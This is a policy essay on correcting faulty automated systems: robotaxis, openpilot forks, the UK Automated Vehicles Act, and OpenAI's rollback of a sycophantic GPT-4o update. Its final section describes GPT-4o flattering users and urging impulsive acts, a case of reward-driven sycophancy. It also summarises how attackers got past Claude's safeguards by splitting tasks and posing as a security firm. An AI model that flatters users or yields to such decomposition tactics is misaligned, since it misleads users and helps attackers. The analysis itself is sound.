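A state could refuse to register cars with an unrepaired defect, as Germany can. This is a blunt measure for a driver-assistance fault, because the car is still usable without the feature. The ban on selling new cars with open recalls keeps more faulty cars from reaching the road but doesn't fix those already sold.

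Unlike a robotaxi passenger, an owner who hears that the software misbehaves in construction zones can turn it off that day and drive the car by hand, without waiting for the maker or NHTSA. It is unclear how many would, given how many drivers stopped watching the road while Autopilot was on.

### Does central control create a single point of failure?

Critics of centrally run fleets can reasonably object that the central system is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. In Wuhan, a fault in one company's system blocked roads across a large city. A hundred private cars would be very unlikely to break down in the same few minutes. Wang suggested that such failures may be harder for robotaxi companies to handle than isolated traffic accidents, because the companies are still trying to make their services profitable.

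The objection is strongest when the cars depend on the company's central operations to keep moving. In San Francisco they needed answers from remote workers, and in Wuhan they apparently needed the connection itself. The problem in such cases is less that the company can control the cars than that the cars cannot manage for a while on their own, and engineers can reduce that dependence.

According to 凤凰网, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to handle an unstable connection, or the loss of remote assistance, with its own onboard system. The standard is meant to be mandatory. A car that loses its connection on an elevated road might then continue to the next exit and park there. Driving on without remote help is harder for the software, and stopping at once will sometimes still be safer, but a car should stop in a live lane only as a last resort.

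A company can also keep more remote workers available than it needs on a normal day, which might have been enough in San Francisco. It can also program cars to move out of an intersection if they get no answer within a minute or so. Limiting the number of cars in one district would help too, though passengers would wait longer.

Gradual release protects against a different danger, a bad update. It protects poorly against rare faults, as the school-bus case showed. It would not have helped in the power cut either, because the confirmation requests had been part of the system for years and every car in the affected area encountered the dark signals on the same evening.

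Independent drivers do not always do better when a failure affects everyone at once. Waymo blamed the gridlock in San Francisco mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and the police had to direct traffic by hand for everyone. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, since human drivers get stuck at dark intersections too. Human drivers couldn't clear the streets on instruction, but once Waymo decided to remove its cars, it could direct all of them to park and then send them home in an order that kept the roads open.

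Privately owned cars also carry this shared risk if they get their software from one maker. The Autopilot recall covered about 450 times as many cars as Waymo has. A faulty braking update that reached even a tenth of them before anyone noticed would affect far more people than the same mistake in a robotaxi fleet. A lost connection matters less for these cars, because their software runs on board and a driver who is paying attention can take over and get the car out of the road.

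## openpilot: driver assistance that owners install and can alter

Owners who install openpilot decide which driving software their cars run, whereas Tesla decides this for its customers, even years after selling them the cars. openpilot is a Level 2 system with public source code from comma.ai, a small company that the programmer George Hotz founded in 2015. Owners install it in cars made by Toyota, Hyundai, Ford and others. Some owners run altered versions, known as forks, which comma.ai did not write and cannot update.

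### How the device controls the car

Comma.ai's current device, the comma four, costs $999 and attaches to the windshield. Its cameras film the road, and a neural network trained on recorded driving computes the car's path. The device then sends steering and speed commands over the network that connects the car's electronic parts. The car must already have electric power steering and, in many cases, adaptive cruise control, because openpilot works through the factory equipment.

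In some car models openpilot controls both steering and speed. In others it only steers, and the factory cruise control still does the braking, according to 凤凰网. After a crash, investigators therefore have to find out both whether openpilot was on and which company's software controlled the brakes.

Comma.ai's *Safety* documentation sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take over at once by pressing the brake or a cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. With the strongest steering the system allows, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one meter sideways. A car in the middle of a highway lane has roughly that much room on each side, so an attentive driver would have about a second to correct a bad steering command.

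A separate layer of code between the driving software and the car blocks commands that break these limits. In an undated blog post about older hardware, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, Comma.ai explained that people can experiment with the neural network without making the car swerve violently, because the limits do not depend on the network.

The system also needs the driver to watch the road. A camera with infrared light for night use monitors the driver for signs of distraction and triggers alerts. Comma.ai added this monitoring in July 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018).

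In the blog post, comma.ai wrote that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This makes sense for steering, since a driver can more easily handle a system that stops steering than one that jerks the wheel. But if a stopped vehicle is ahead, doing nothing is safe only if the driver brakes.

### The 2016 letter and the release of the code

Comma.ai originally planned to sell a closed product. In 2016 it announced the comma one, a $999 add-on for certain Hondas. On 27 October, before any had gone on sale, NHTSA sent the company a letter and a special order with 15 questions, the first about how the device was installed. The agency urged comma.ai to delay selling it "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", according to The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016). Comma.ai had until 10 November to answer or face fines of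 $21,000 a day. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA also warned it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective.

Hotz canceled the comma one the next day, complaining on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and had not attempted a dialog. NHTSA had not asked him to cancel it. The agency wanted the kind of safety information it expects from the rest of the industry, the Eno Center for Transportation argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*. The company would, however, have had to answer under oath. Hotz had some grounds for feeling singled out, since much of the letter would have applied equally to Tesla and other carmakers, according to Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016).

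Comma.ai later published its driving software as openpilot. In August 2017 Hotz told Fortune (2017) that 73 drivers were using it. By late 2026, comma.ai counted more than 30,000 cars and about 415 million miles, including some that people drove themselves. In 2025, when the total was just over 100 million miles, the company said openpilot had driven 56 percent of them.

Publishing the code limited what a regulator could achieve with another letter to comma.ai. In 2016 NHTSA was dealing with one company and a product nobody owned yet. It can still investigate comma.ai and restrict its sales, but other people now have copies of the software and can keep changing and sharing them.

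### Five crashes under investigation

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26007, into openpilot and three generations of comma.ai's devices. The investigation covers five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured in four. The agency had learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and contacts with police, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

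One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing while officers dealt with another accident. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. According to a TechCrunch report summarized by 凤凰网, the Toyota had a comma device running FrogPilot, a fork that comma.ai does not maintain. Comma.ai told NHTSA only that the device "appears to have been running" third-party software, Lambert reported.

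The public evidence does not yet support blaming the fork. Nobody has shown that FrogPilot had weakened a safeguard, or that the official version would have stopped in time. Even a fork that followed all of comma.ai's safety rules could hit a parked police car. Comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and that the system limits how hard it brakes.

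Closed systems have the same weakness. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began with Teslas hitting stationary emergency vehicles, and in March 2026 the NTSB reported on Fords that had hit stationary cars with driver assistance on. The NTSB criticized the limits of Ford's driver monitoring, among other things.

Five crashes in 415 million miles is not a crash rate, because NHTSA chose these crashes for their similarity and comma.ai may never have heard of others. No independent estimate of openpilot's crash rate appears to exist. Comma.ai advertises openpilot as the highest-rated driver assistance on the road, but a good rating for one official release is not evidence about later releases, let alone forks.

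### Correcting the official version and the forks

Comma.ai has a good chance of noticing a fault in the official version. By default, a device uploads video of the road, its location, data from the car's network and records of software crashes, according to *openpilot Documentation*. It uploads video of the driver only if the owner opts in, so the company may be able to see that a car failed to slow for a stopped truck but not whether the driver was looking at a phone. Owners can also turn off data collection altogether.

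If NHTSA found a safety defect in the device or its official software, comma.ai would probably have to file the recall. According to Transport Topics, the agency told Hotz in the 2016 letter that his company would count as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment. Toyota did not make or install the device, so it would have little reason to be involved. State registration records list cars but not devices added to them, so comma.ai would have to reach owners through its own sales records and messages to connected devices.

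It is less clear who would file a recall for a fault that exists only in a fork. The fork's developer may be a volunteer who gives the code away and has no customer list, and comma.ai could reasonably say that it did not write the faulty code.

The repair would also travel differently. Suppose comma.ai improves the way openpilot detects stopped vehicles:

1. A device with the official software can receive the new version over the air.
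2. A device with a fork gets the improvement only after the fork's developer copies it into that version and releases an update.
3. If the developer has lost interest, the owner has to switch to another version or make the change personally.

Comma.ai tests its releases in simulation, on hardware and in cars. Its documentation describes a closet where ten devices continuously replay recorded drives. These tests don't cover how a release works with a fork's own changes, so the fork's developer has to test the combination, probably with far less equipment.

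Comma.ai could send an update that disables a dangerous function in the official version, much as Tesla could in its cars, but Comma.ai could not do this to a fork. The owner can always unplug the device and go back to the factory system, which is simpler than waiting for a company to decide, but first has to learn that there is a problem.

### Comma.ai's rules for forks

Comma.ai allows forks but sets conditions. Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, braking and acceleration. If they change the safety code, they must keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them, and stop using the openpilot name. Comma.ai bans from its servers developers who break these rules, along with their users.

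This works best on developers who want to stay on good terms with the company. One large fork, sunnypilot, has adopted the policy. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* warns that violators will lose access to both comma.ai's channels and sunnypilot's.

Other developers have accepted the penalty. Apilot, a fork with instructions in Korean, remained available with a notice on its download page that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe and that devices that upload data will be banned. The page advises anyone with doubts to install the official version and tells everyone else that accidents are their own responsibility.

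A ban cuts the owner off from comma.ai's online services, such as access to recorded drives, but the device can still steer the car. Comma.ai markets the comma four as needing no app, subscription or account, so the company has little to withhold. A ban also stops comma.ai from receiving data from a car that may have weaker safeguards than most, which makes the company less likely to learn of a crash.

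The company could try to build devices that run only software it has approved. That would give it much more control over unsafe forks, but would stop owners from making the repairs and improvements that attract many of them to openpilot.

### What owners gain from open code

Many of comma.ai's customers want better driver assistance without replacing a car they like. Factory systems in older cars may steer only when the car is about to cross a lane line, or may stop steering on highway curves. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to improve the software in a car it sold eight years ago, but volunteers have added openpilot support for models such as the 2018 Honda N-Box and the 2021 Acura TLX. Comma.ai now lists more than 350 compatible models and tells owners of other modern cars that they can probably add support themselves if they have some programming skills.

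Open code also lets outsiders check a fix without the company's cooperation, because anyone can compare two published versions of openpilot line by line. By contrast, when Tesla changed the sensitivity of its attention checks after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA had to ask the company what it had changed. An openpilot user who finds a mistake can fix it that day and offer the fix to comma.ai, which may then send it to all users.

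Owners who can read openpilot's code may still not understand it. Fontana (2021), in a university thesis on openpilot, found that more than 200 people had contributed to the software but that no technical documentation explained what each component did. The neural network is even harder to understand. A programmer can read the rule that limits steering but can't tell from the code why the network failed to react to a particular police car. Finding out takes recorded drives and extensive testing, and comma.ai has far more of both than a volunteer does.

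### A closer match for open-weight AI

A comma device running official software is much like an ordinary connected car. The customer owns it, but comma.ai receives its data and can update it. Once the owner installs a fork, comma.ai cannot impose a correction, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot. If comma.ai deleted openpilot from its website, existing copies would still work, as they do when an AI developer withdraws such a model.

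The person best placed to correct a modified copy of openpilot or of an open-weight model may be someone the original developer has never met. The developer of an openpilot fork can send a repair to thousands of users, or leave a known fault in place for all of them. So can a programmer who retrains an open-weight model and publishes the result.

Openpilot is still easier to control in some ways than a downloaded language model, which can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Openpilot needs a device in the car, and comma.ai makes the devices that NHTSA is investigating, so the agency can at least restrict new sales. A car that hits a police vehicle also leaves a wreck, witnesses and a device that investigators can examine, whereas a model used for fraud on a home computer may leave no evidence that its developer or a regulator would see.

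## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: requiring oversight whoever owns the car

An openpilot owner who loses trust in the software can unplug the device and drive home. Someone who buys a fully driverless car may not have a license, and the car will need updates, repairs and help when it gets stuck. A robotaxi company provides all of this for its own cars. Britain has passed a law that would require companies to provide much of it for privately owned cars, but the main provisions were not yet in force in late 2026.

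### Why owners would not supervise their own cars

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms. The review ended with their report *Automated Vehicles* (2022).

In 2019 the commissions had proposed that the registered keeper, usually the owner, should insure, maintain and oversee a private driverless car. The government could later require keepers to hire a professional. Many respondents disliked the idea because they doubted that private individuals could manage oversight, cybersecurity and software installation. They also thought it would not be possible to keep private cars distinct from passenger services once people leased cars for short periods or lent them out through online platforms.

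The next year the commissions proposed a simpler rule: any vehicle traveling with nobody ready to drive it would need a licensed operator, whoever owned it. Of the 74 respondents who answered the question, 58 agreed. Some of them, including the insurer Aviva, expected the government to revisit the rule once private citizens could use the technology safely. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, wanted owning such a car to be much like owning any other, with the operator handling only technical work such as installing updates.

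The commissions kept the rule in their final report. They expected driverless cars to appeal to people who cannot drive because of age or disability, and thought these owners might struggle with complex technical duties. A driver often notices when a car pulls to one side or brakes late, but a passenger who has never driven may not realize that anything is wrong.

They also warned that operators would need enough staff for peak demand, because a flash flood or a protest could leave many cars needing help at once. The San Francisco power cut caused this problem for Waymo nearly four years later.

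### A maker and an operator for every driverless car

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely follows this plan. The government must authorize a car before it can legally drive itself in Great Britain. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. An authorization can cover one car or a whole type, and it specifies where and under what conditions the car may drive itself.

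The Act distinguishes two kinds of self-driving. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls and must be fit and licensed to drive, but does not have to watch the road. If the car needs help, it issues a demand to take over and allows time to respond. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, but Britain has not chosen a figure. While the system is on, the Act generally protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives. In the second kind, nobody has to be ready to take over, and the car may be empty.

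Every authorized car of either kind must have an "authorized self-driving entity" at all times. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps meeting the self-driving test, even after a customer has bought it. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests that the company would have to show it can pay for software updates throughout the car's life. The duty to keep the car meeting the test would apply all the time, whereas a US recall begins only when the maker or NHTSA decides that a defect exists.

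A car traveling with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The maker can be the operator but doesn't have to be. The Law Commissions feared that combining the roles by law would give a few large developers a monopoly. If the roles are separate, an owner who dislikes one operator may be able to switch to another. But when an update fails, the maker can blame how the operator installed it, and the operator can blame the update.

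### Powers to demand information and stop the cars

The government can require both companies to collect safety information and share it with public authorities or with businesses such as insurers. It can also demand documents and interviews during an investigation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. The person a company nominates as responsible for the information can also be liable. These offenses seem meant to deter conduct like Cruise's omission of a crucial fact from its account of the 2023 crash.

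The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorization without the company's consent if a requirement has not been met, if the car no longer meets the self-driving test, or if the car has committed a traffic infraction. It can also suspend or temporarily change the authorization if it only suspects one of these problems and plans to investigate. This seems to mean that one car running a red light could be enough for the government to act.

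The government could bar a whole model from motorways by changing its authorization, even if the maker has already sold the cars, much as California's DMV barred Waymo's fleet from freeways. It would not need to find the owners first, because the change takes effect when the government notifies the company.

An owner could therefore set out in a car that had just lost its authorization. The Act requires rules to make this less likely, and a user-in-charge who could not reasonably have known about the change keeps their legal protection. In December 2025, the Department for Transport was still asking how companies should tell people about such changes.

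A minister may find these powers hard to use against private cars, because suspending a popular model could leave thousands of people unable to get to work in a car they had paid for. The commissions recommended that authorizations should not expire after a set period, partly because buyers need to be able to rely on them. Milder measures include fines and compliance notices. CMS points out that the government can also issue notices when a company breaks a requirement and road users suffer even "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

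### The position in late 2026

In June 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the authorization and licensing provisions as not in force. The government cannot authorize any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government was consulting on a draft and planned to present a final version in 2027. Under the draft, cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

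The consultation closed on 9 September, and the full scheme should follow in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the government also has to write detailed regulations before it can allow privately owned automated vehicles on the roads, and much of what the Act will mean for owners depends on these regulations.

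Passenger services have a separate permit scheme, which opened in May 2026, but no one had used it by early September. London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology and takes bookings through Uber, still had a person in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explained that the cars run under private-hire licenses, which require a human driver. Britain therefore has not yet applied its new rules to a driverless fleet, let alone to private cars.

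### A private car misses a critical update

Suppose a retired man who no longer drives owns a driverless car. The maker discovers that the model sometimes misreads temporary traffic lights, and sends out a correction on Monday. His car is in an underground garage with no signal, so it doesn't receive the correction. On Thursday he asks the car to take him to a hospital appointment.

The operator is the company most likely to notice the problem, since the owner may not know the update exists. The operator's general duty under the Act covers problems that arise during a journey, and this one arose while the car was in a garage. But the Act also allows rules about the vehicles, so the regulations could require a software check before every departure. The Department for Transport expects operators to monitor the status of their vehicles.

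The maker has to supply a correction that works, because it is responsible for keeping the car up to standard. The operator would probably have to install it. The Law Commissions thought operators might have to install updates and carry out maintenance checks, at least in the early years. But the department says a private owner may remain responsible for insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy. The owner in this case might have to move the car to a place with a signal, which would be difficult if he can't drive it and the car shouldn't drive itself.

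It is less clear whether the car may leave on Thursday. Under the Act, missing an update does not by itself cancel an authorization. The operator could refuse to oversee the trip, in which case the car could not legally travel without a driver. The government could also make the update a condition of authorization, or suspend the authorization. If neither acted, the car might be able to set off legally with the fault.

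The regulations should close this gap. They could require the maker to label critical updates and set a deadline for installing them. After the deadline, the operator would refuse new trips for any car without the update but let it finish a trip already under way. The deadline could be short for a fault that makes cars ignore red lights and longer for a less dangerous one. The operator would also need a way to deal with cars stuck in garages, such as sending a technician.

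If the car hit someone on the way to the hospital, the insurer would compensate the victim and could try to recover the money from the maker. If the owner was hurt too, his failure to install the update might reduce what the insurer owed him. The department expects courts to decide such cases one by one. A court would presumably be more lenient with an owner who never heard about the update than with one who had dismissed several warnings.

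A car with a steering wheel and a licensed owner is a much easier case, because the owner could switch off the self-driving feature and drive to the hospital.

### What oversight from a distance cannot replace

A licensed operator could give a private car most of the remote help that a robotaxi gets, but it would have more trouble with physical maintenance. Waymo can bring its cars back to a depot, where its own staff can clean a camera or replace a worn tire. A private car is kept at its owner's home, so even if the operator can see from the data that a sensor is dirty, somebody has to go and clean it. An owner who is short of money may also put off a costly repair.

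The operator can refuse to oversee the car in the meantime, so a neglected car would at least stay parked. But owners are the operator's customers, and an operator that often refuses trips may lose business to a less strict one. The government will have to watch for this. The commissions recommended letting the regulator inspect remote operations centers and requiring operators to explain in advance how they will maintain vehicles, install updates and manage incidents.

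German law places more of the responsibility on the owner, because the keeper of a driverless car has to provide its technical supervision. According to the Law Commissions, the supervisor must have a driving license, be a qualified engineer or certified technician in a relevant field, and take a course from the car's manufacturer. Few keepers could meet these requirements, so most private owners would have to hire someone, and their cars might end up with professional oversight much like that in Britain. The main difference is that under the British scheme, the government can inspect and punish a licensed company. A British owner would still have some responsibility, since sending the car out without a licensed operator would be an offense.

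The commissions chose to regulate the company because they thought safety might depend less on individual skill than on good connections, suitable screens and alert staff. They also worried that new criminal penalties for remote workers could put the blame on people who were overworked or badly equipped. The worker in Michigan who told a Waymo car that it was not facing an active school bus made a serious mistake, but a regulator would also want to know what the worker could see on the screen and how many other cars were waiting for an answer.

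### Which driverless cars people may be able to buy

No carmaker appears to sell private buyers a car that they can already use with nobody ready to drive. Tesla has the most ambitious plans. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that its chief executive, Elon Musk, was preparing to make hundreds of thousands of customers' existing cars fully self-driving. In October Tesla described a narrower plan that covered only cars that owners add to its managed Robotaxi fleet. Under the British scheme, Tesla would probably be both the self-driving entity and the operator for such a car.

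Tesla also wants to sell the Cybercab, which it began using commercially in small numbers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab has no conventional brake pedal, gas pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, so Tesla may have decided that some of those standards did not apply to it. Without those controls, a private owner could also be unable to move the car if its authorization were suspended or an update failed.

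Other makers are concentrating on supervised systems. In *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car*, McNamara (2026) described BMW and Renault as competing with Chinese carmakers in the European market for "L2++" systems, an industry name for advanced Level 2 driver assistance rather than self-driving. The British scheme of entities and operators would not apply to these cars, and their makers could correct them only as Tesla corrects Autopilot.

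### What owners would give up

One drawback of professional oversight is that owners lose some privacy. According to the Department for Transport, overseeing a driverless journey could include monitoring the car's location, planned route, occupants and load. The operator of a private car could learn about nearly every trip its owner makes, whereas a robotaxi company learns only about the trips a passenger takes with it. The car would also record when it was driving itself, and store more detailed sensor data if it crashed.

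This data can also help the owner. If it shows that the car was driving itself when it crashed, an injured owner may be able to claim compensation that a driver at fault would not get. The Act also requires rules on data sharing to state what the sharing is for, and sharing for an unauthorized purpose can be a crime. These limits are useful, but they don't stop a company from building a long record of someone's movements, so the regulations could also require operators to delete the details of uneventful trips after a short period.

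Owners would lose much of their freedom to refuse changes. A Tesla owner could leave part of the Autopilot remedy switched off, but an operator could refuse to oversee a driverless car until it had the whole update. Such a refusal makes sense for a proven safety repair but is harder to defend for an update that nobody has tried on a large scale, such as the Waymo release that introduced the school-bus fault.

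The government could check important changes before they reach private cars, and the department has asked when new software should require a new authorization. Checking every update would delay urgent repairs, but without any checks the owner would depend entirely on the maker's testing. A reasonable compromise would let makers send narrow corrections at once and require approval for changes to where or how the car drives. However, it can be hard to tell a narrow change from a broad one. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, was caused by an old rule combined with new predictions.

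The owner would also depend on the maker staying in business. Because a car must have a self-driving entity at all times, someone has to take over if the original company fails. The Act includes a backstop procedure for authorizations whose entity is defunct, but that procedure doesn't provide software updates. If Cruise had sold its cars to the public, their owners would have needed another company willing to take responsibility for software it had not written. Without one, owners could still drive a car that had manual controls, but a car without them might be worth little more than its parts.

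Requiring the maker to be financially sound reduces this risk. The department has suggested that a company might use insurance as part of the evidence that it is sound. A policy that paid another firm to maintain the software for several years would be especially useful to owners. A car could also lose its driverless function while its maker was still financially sound, because the department's list of possible requirements includes a car's ability to recognize and enforce its own maximum operating life. Buyers should know that limit in advance, because a car that will stop driving itself after ten years will be worth much less by its ninth year.

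Repair raises a similar conflict. The Act amends the offenses of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts. Restricting changes to a driverless car's software is reasonable, because a mistake could injure people who never agreed to the risk and a company can hardly guarantee the safety of code that a stranger has altered. An owner who wanted to install something like an openpilot fork would probably have to find a company willing to seek authorization for it.

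Giving the maker control over every repair would be harder to justify. Any competent garage can replace ordinary brake pads, and owners would pay more if only the maker's workshops could do it. The regulations could leave mechanical work open to all garages and require makers to publish the tests for parts that affect the sensors. Even then, a cracked windshield might need a specialist if the car's cameras are mounted behind it.

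## GPT-4o's flattering update: correcting a hosted model

Every copy of a hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider controls, so no copy misses an update for lack of signal, as a car parked in a garage can. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, used this control to undo a faulty update to its model GPT-4o about five days after it began releasing the update. Withdrawing the model itself took much longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days because users protested, and removed it again in February 2026.

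### How training made the model flatter its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and OpenAI kept revising it under the same name. OpenAI began releasing the faulty revision on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The fullest account of it is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honest answers. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, which carries reporting by The Wall Street Journal. More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse, so it might have encouraged someone to quit a job in a temper.

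OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

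Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer.

| Answer | Score on main signal | Score for user approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Training favors the candid answer until user approval counts for more than 37.5 percent of the total. Above that, it favors flattery, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

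The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from two pieces of software that caused trouble only in combination.

OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up can record that someone enjoyed praise for their business plan, but not their regret if they later lose their savings.

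### Why the tests did not stop the release

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model flattering ordinary users.

The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while others kept the old one. This was poor evidence against sycophancy, because the update had trained the model to produce answers people like, and users could be expected to like flattery.

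Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague unease because its metrics were good, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

OpenAI's decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it probably did then. A new personality often feels strange to people who know the old one, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few. But a change of personality is hardly urgent, so OpenAI could have taken another week to find out what the testers had noticed.

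### From release to rollback

OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm because it required no new training. On Monday OpenAI began rolling ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

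ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure affected a great many people. A slower release would have helped, because anyone could find GPT-4o's flattery in a few minutes. Waymo's fault was rare, so gradual release did little against it. If OpenAI had given the update to 1 percent of its users for a week, the same complaints would probably have appeared online, with far fewer people affected.

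To Vima reported that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI rolled back the April update and restored a March version. An older version is quick to restore because it already exists, but restoring it also brings back its faults.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release even when its metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had said little about this one, expecting the change to be subtle. Outsiders can see some later changes, such as settings that let users choose ChatGPT's tone and adjust its warmth. It is harder to tell whether concerns about behavior block releases, since the public rarely hears about updates that a company holds back.

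### Five kinds of correction

A provider has options besides rolling a model back. O'Brien and colleagues sorted them into five kinds in 2023, drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and others. Companies have since used all five, though often for reasons other than the catastrophic risks the framework was meant for.

OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access to its cybersecurity models, introduced in August 2026 for "approved defenders". Approval keeps out many attackers, but the provider still has to check what approved customers do.

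Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced weekly usage limits for subscribers in August 2025, after some ran its coding tool around the clock and others shared or resold their accounts. The company mainly wanted to save computing power, but the same cap would slow someone using the model to write thousands of fraudulent messages.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it could move conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This corrected GPT-4o fairly precisely by limiting its use where flattery could do the most damage, while leaving it available for requests such as recipes. But it could also switch users who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o to a different model mid-conversation.

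OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. O'Brien and colleagues recommend being able to remove this feature because further training can make a model more dangerous in some fields. OpenAI has not given safety as its reason, so the decision may be purely commercial.

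Approved customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity program may use it only in "explicitly authorized engagements". This limit is harder to enforce than a cap on requests, because the same request to find a weakness in a network could come from the network's owner or from a thief.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

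The April rollback doesn't fit neatly into any of the five. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier versions mainly under shutdown, and note that a provider may have to withdraw several versions at once if it isn't sure the previous one is free of the fault. OpenAI went back only one version, and GPT-4o continued to flatter people.

### What a provider can see

To find problems that need correcting, a provider can log what people ask a hosted model. Nobody could read every conversation, so automated classifiers flag those with signs of misuse, such as fraud or malware. Staff can then review the flagged conversations and ban accounts.

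The review matters because serious misuse is rare. Suppose people have ten million conversations with a model in a day and 100 involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag about 10,090 conversations, of which fewer than one in a hundred are harmful. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban thousands of innocent people. It can do better by looking for accounts with repeated flags or by combining the flags with outside tips. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a permanent security team that does both.

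Anthropic described one such case in a misuse report published in November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude's coding tool and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. To get around the model's safeguards, the attackers split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and pretended to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them and informed the affected organizations and the authorities.

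A provider is much more likely to spot such a campaign than the developer of a model running on the attackers' own computers. But Anthropic found this one only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and a banned group can open new accounts or move to another model.

Flattery is harder for a provider to detect than an attack, because the conversation may look friendly and the user may be pleased with it. Similarly, few drivers complained about Autopilot before its recall. The provider would have to judge whether the model's replies were reinforcing a delusion or were just kind, often without knowing anything about the user's life outside the chat.

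Searching for such cases also means examining the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy promises limit these searches. Under some business contracts, the provider does not store requests after answering them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but if the provider later discovers a pattern of misuse, it cannot go back and read the earlier requests.

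When a company builds an app on a hosted model, the provider may also see only one customer sending requests on behalf of thousands of people it cannot identify. O'Brien and colleagues suggest requiring such companies to verify their users and share data. Otherwise, the provider may have to either leave one abuser alone or cut off everyone who uses the app.

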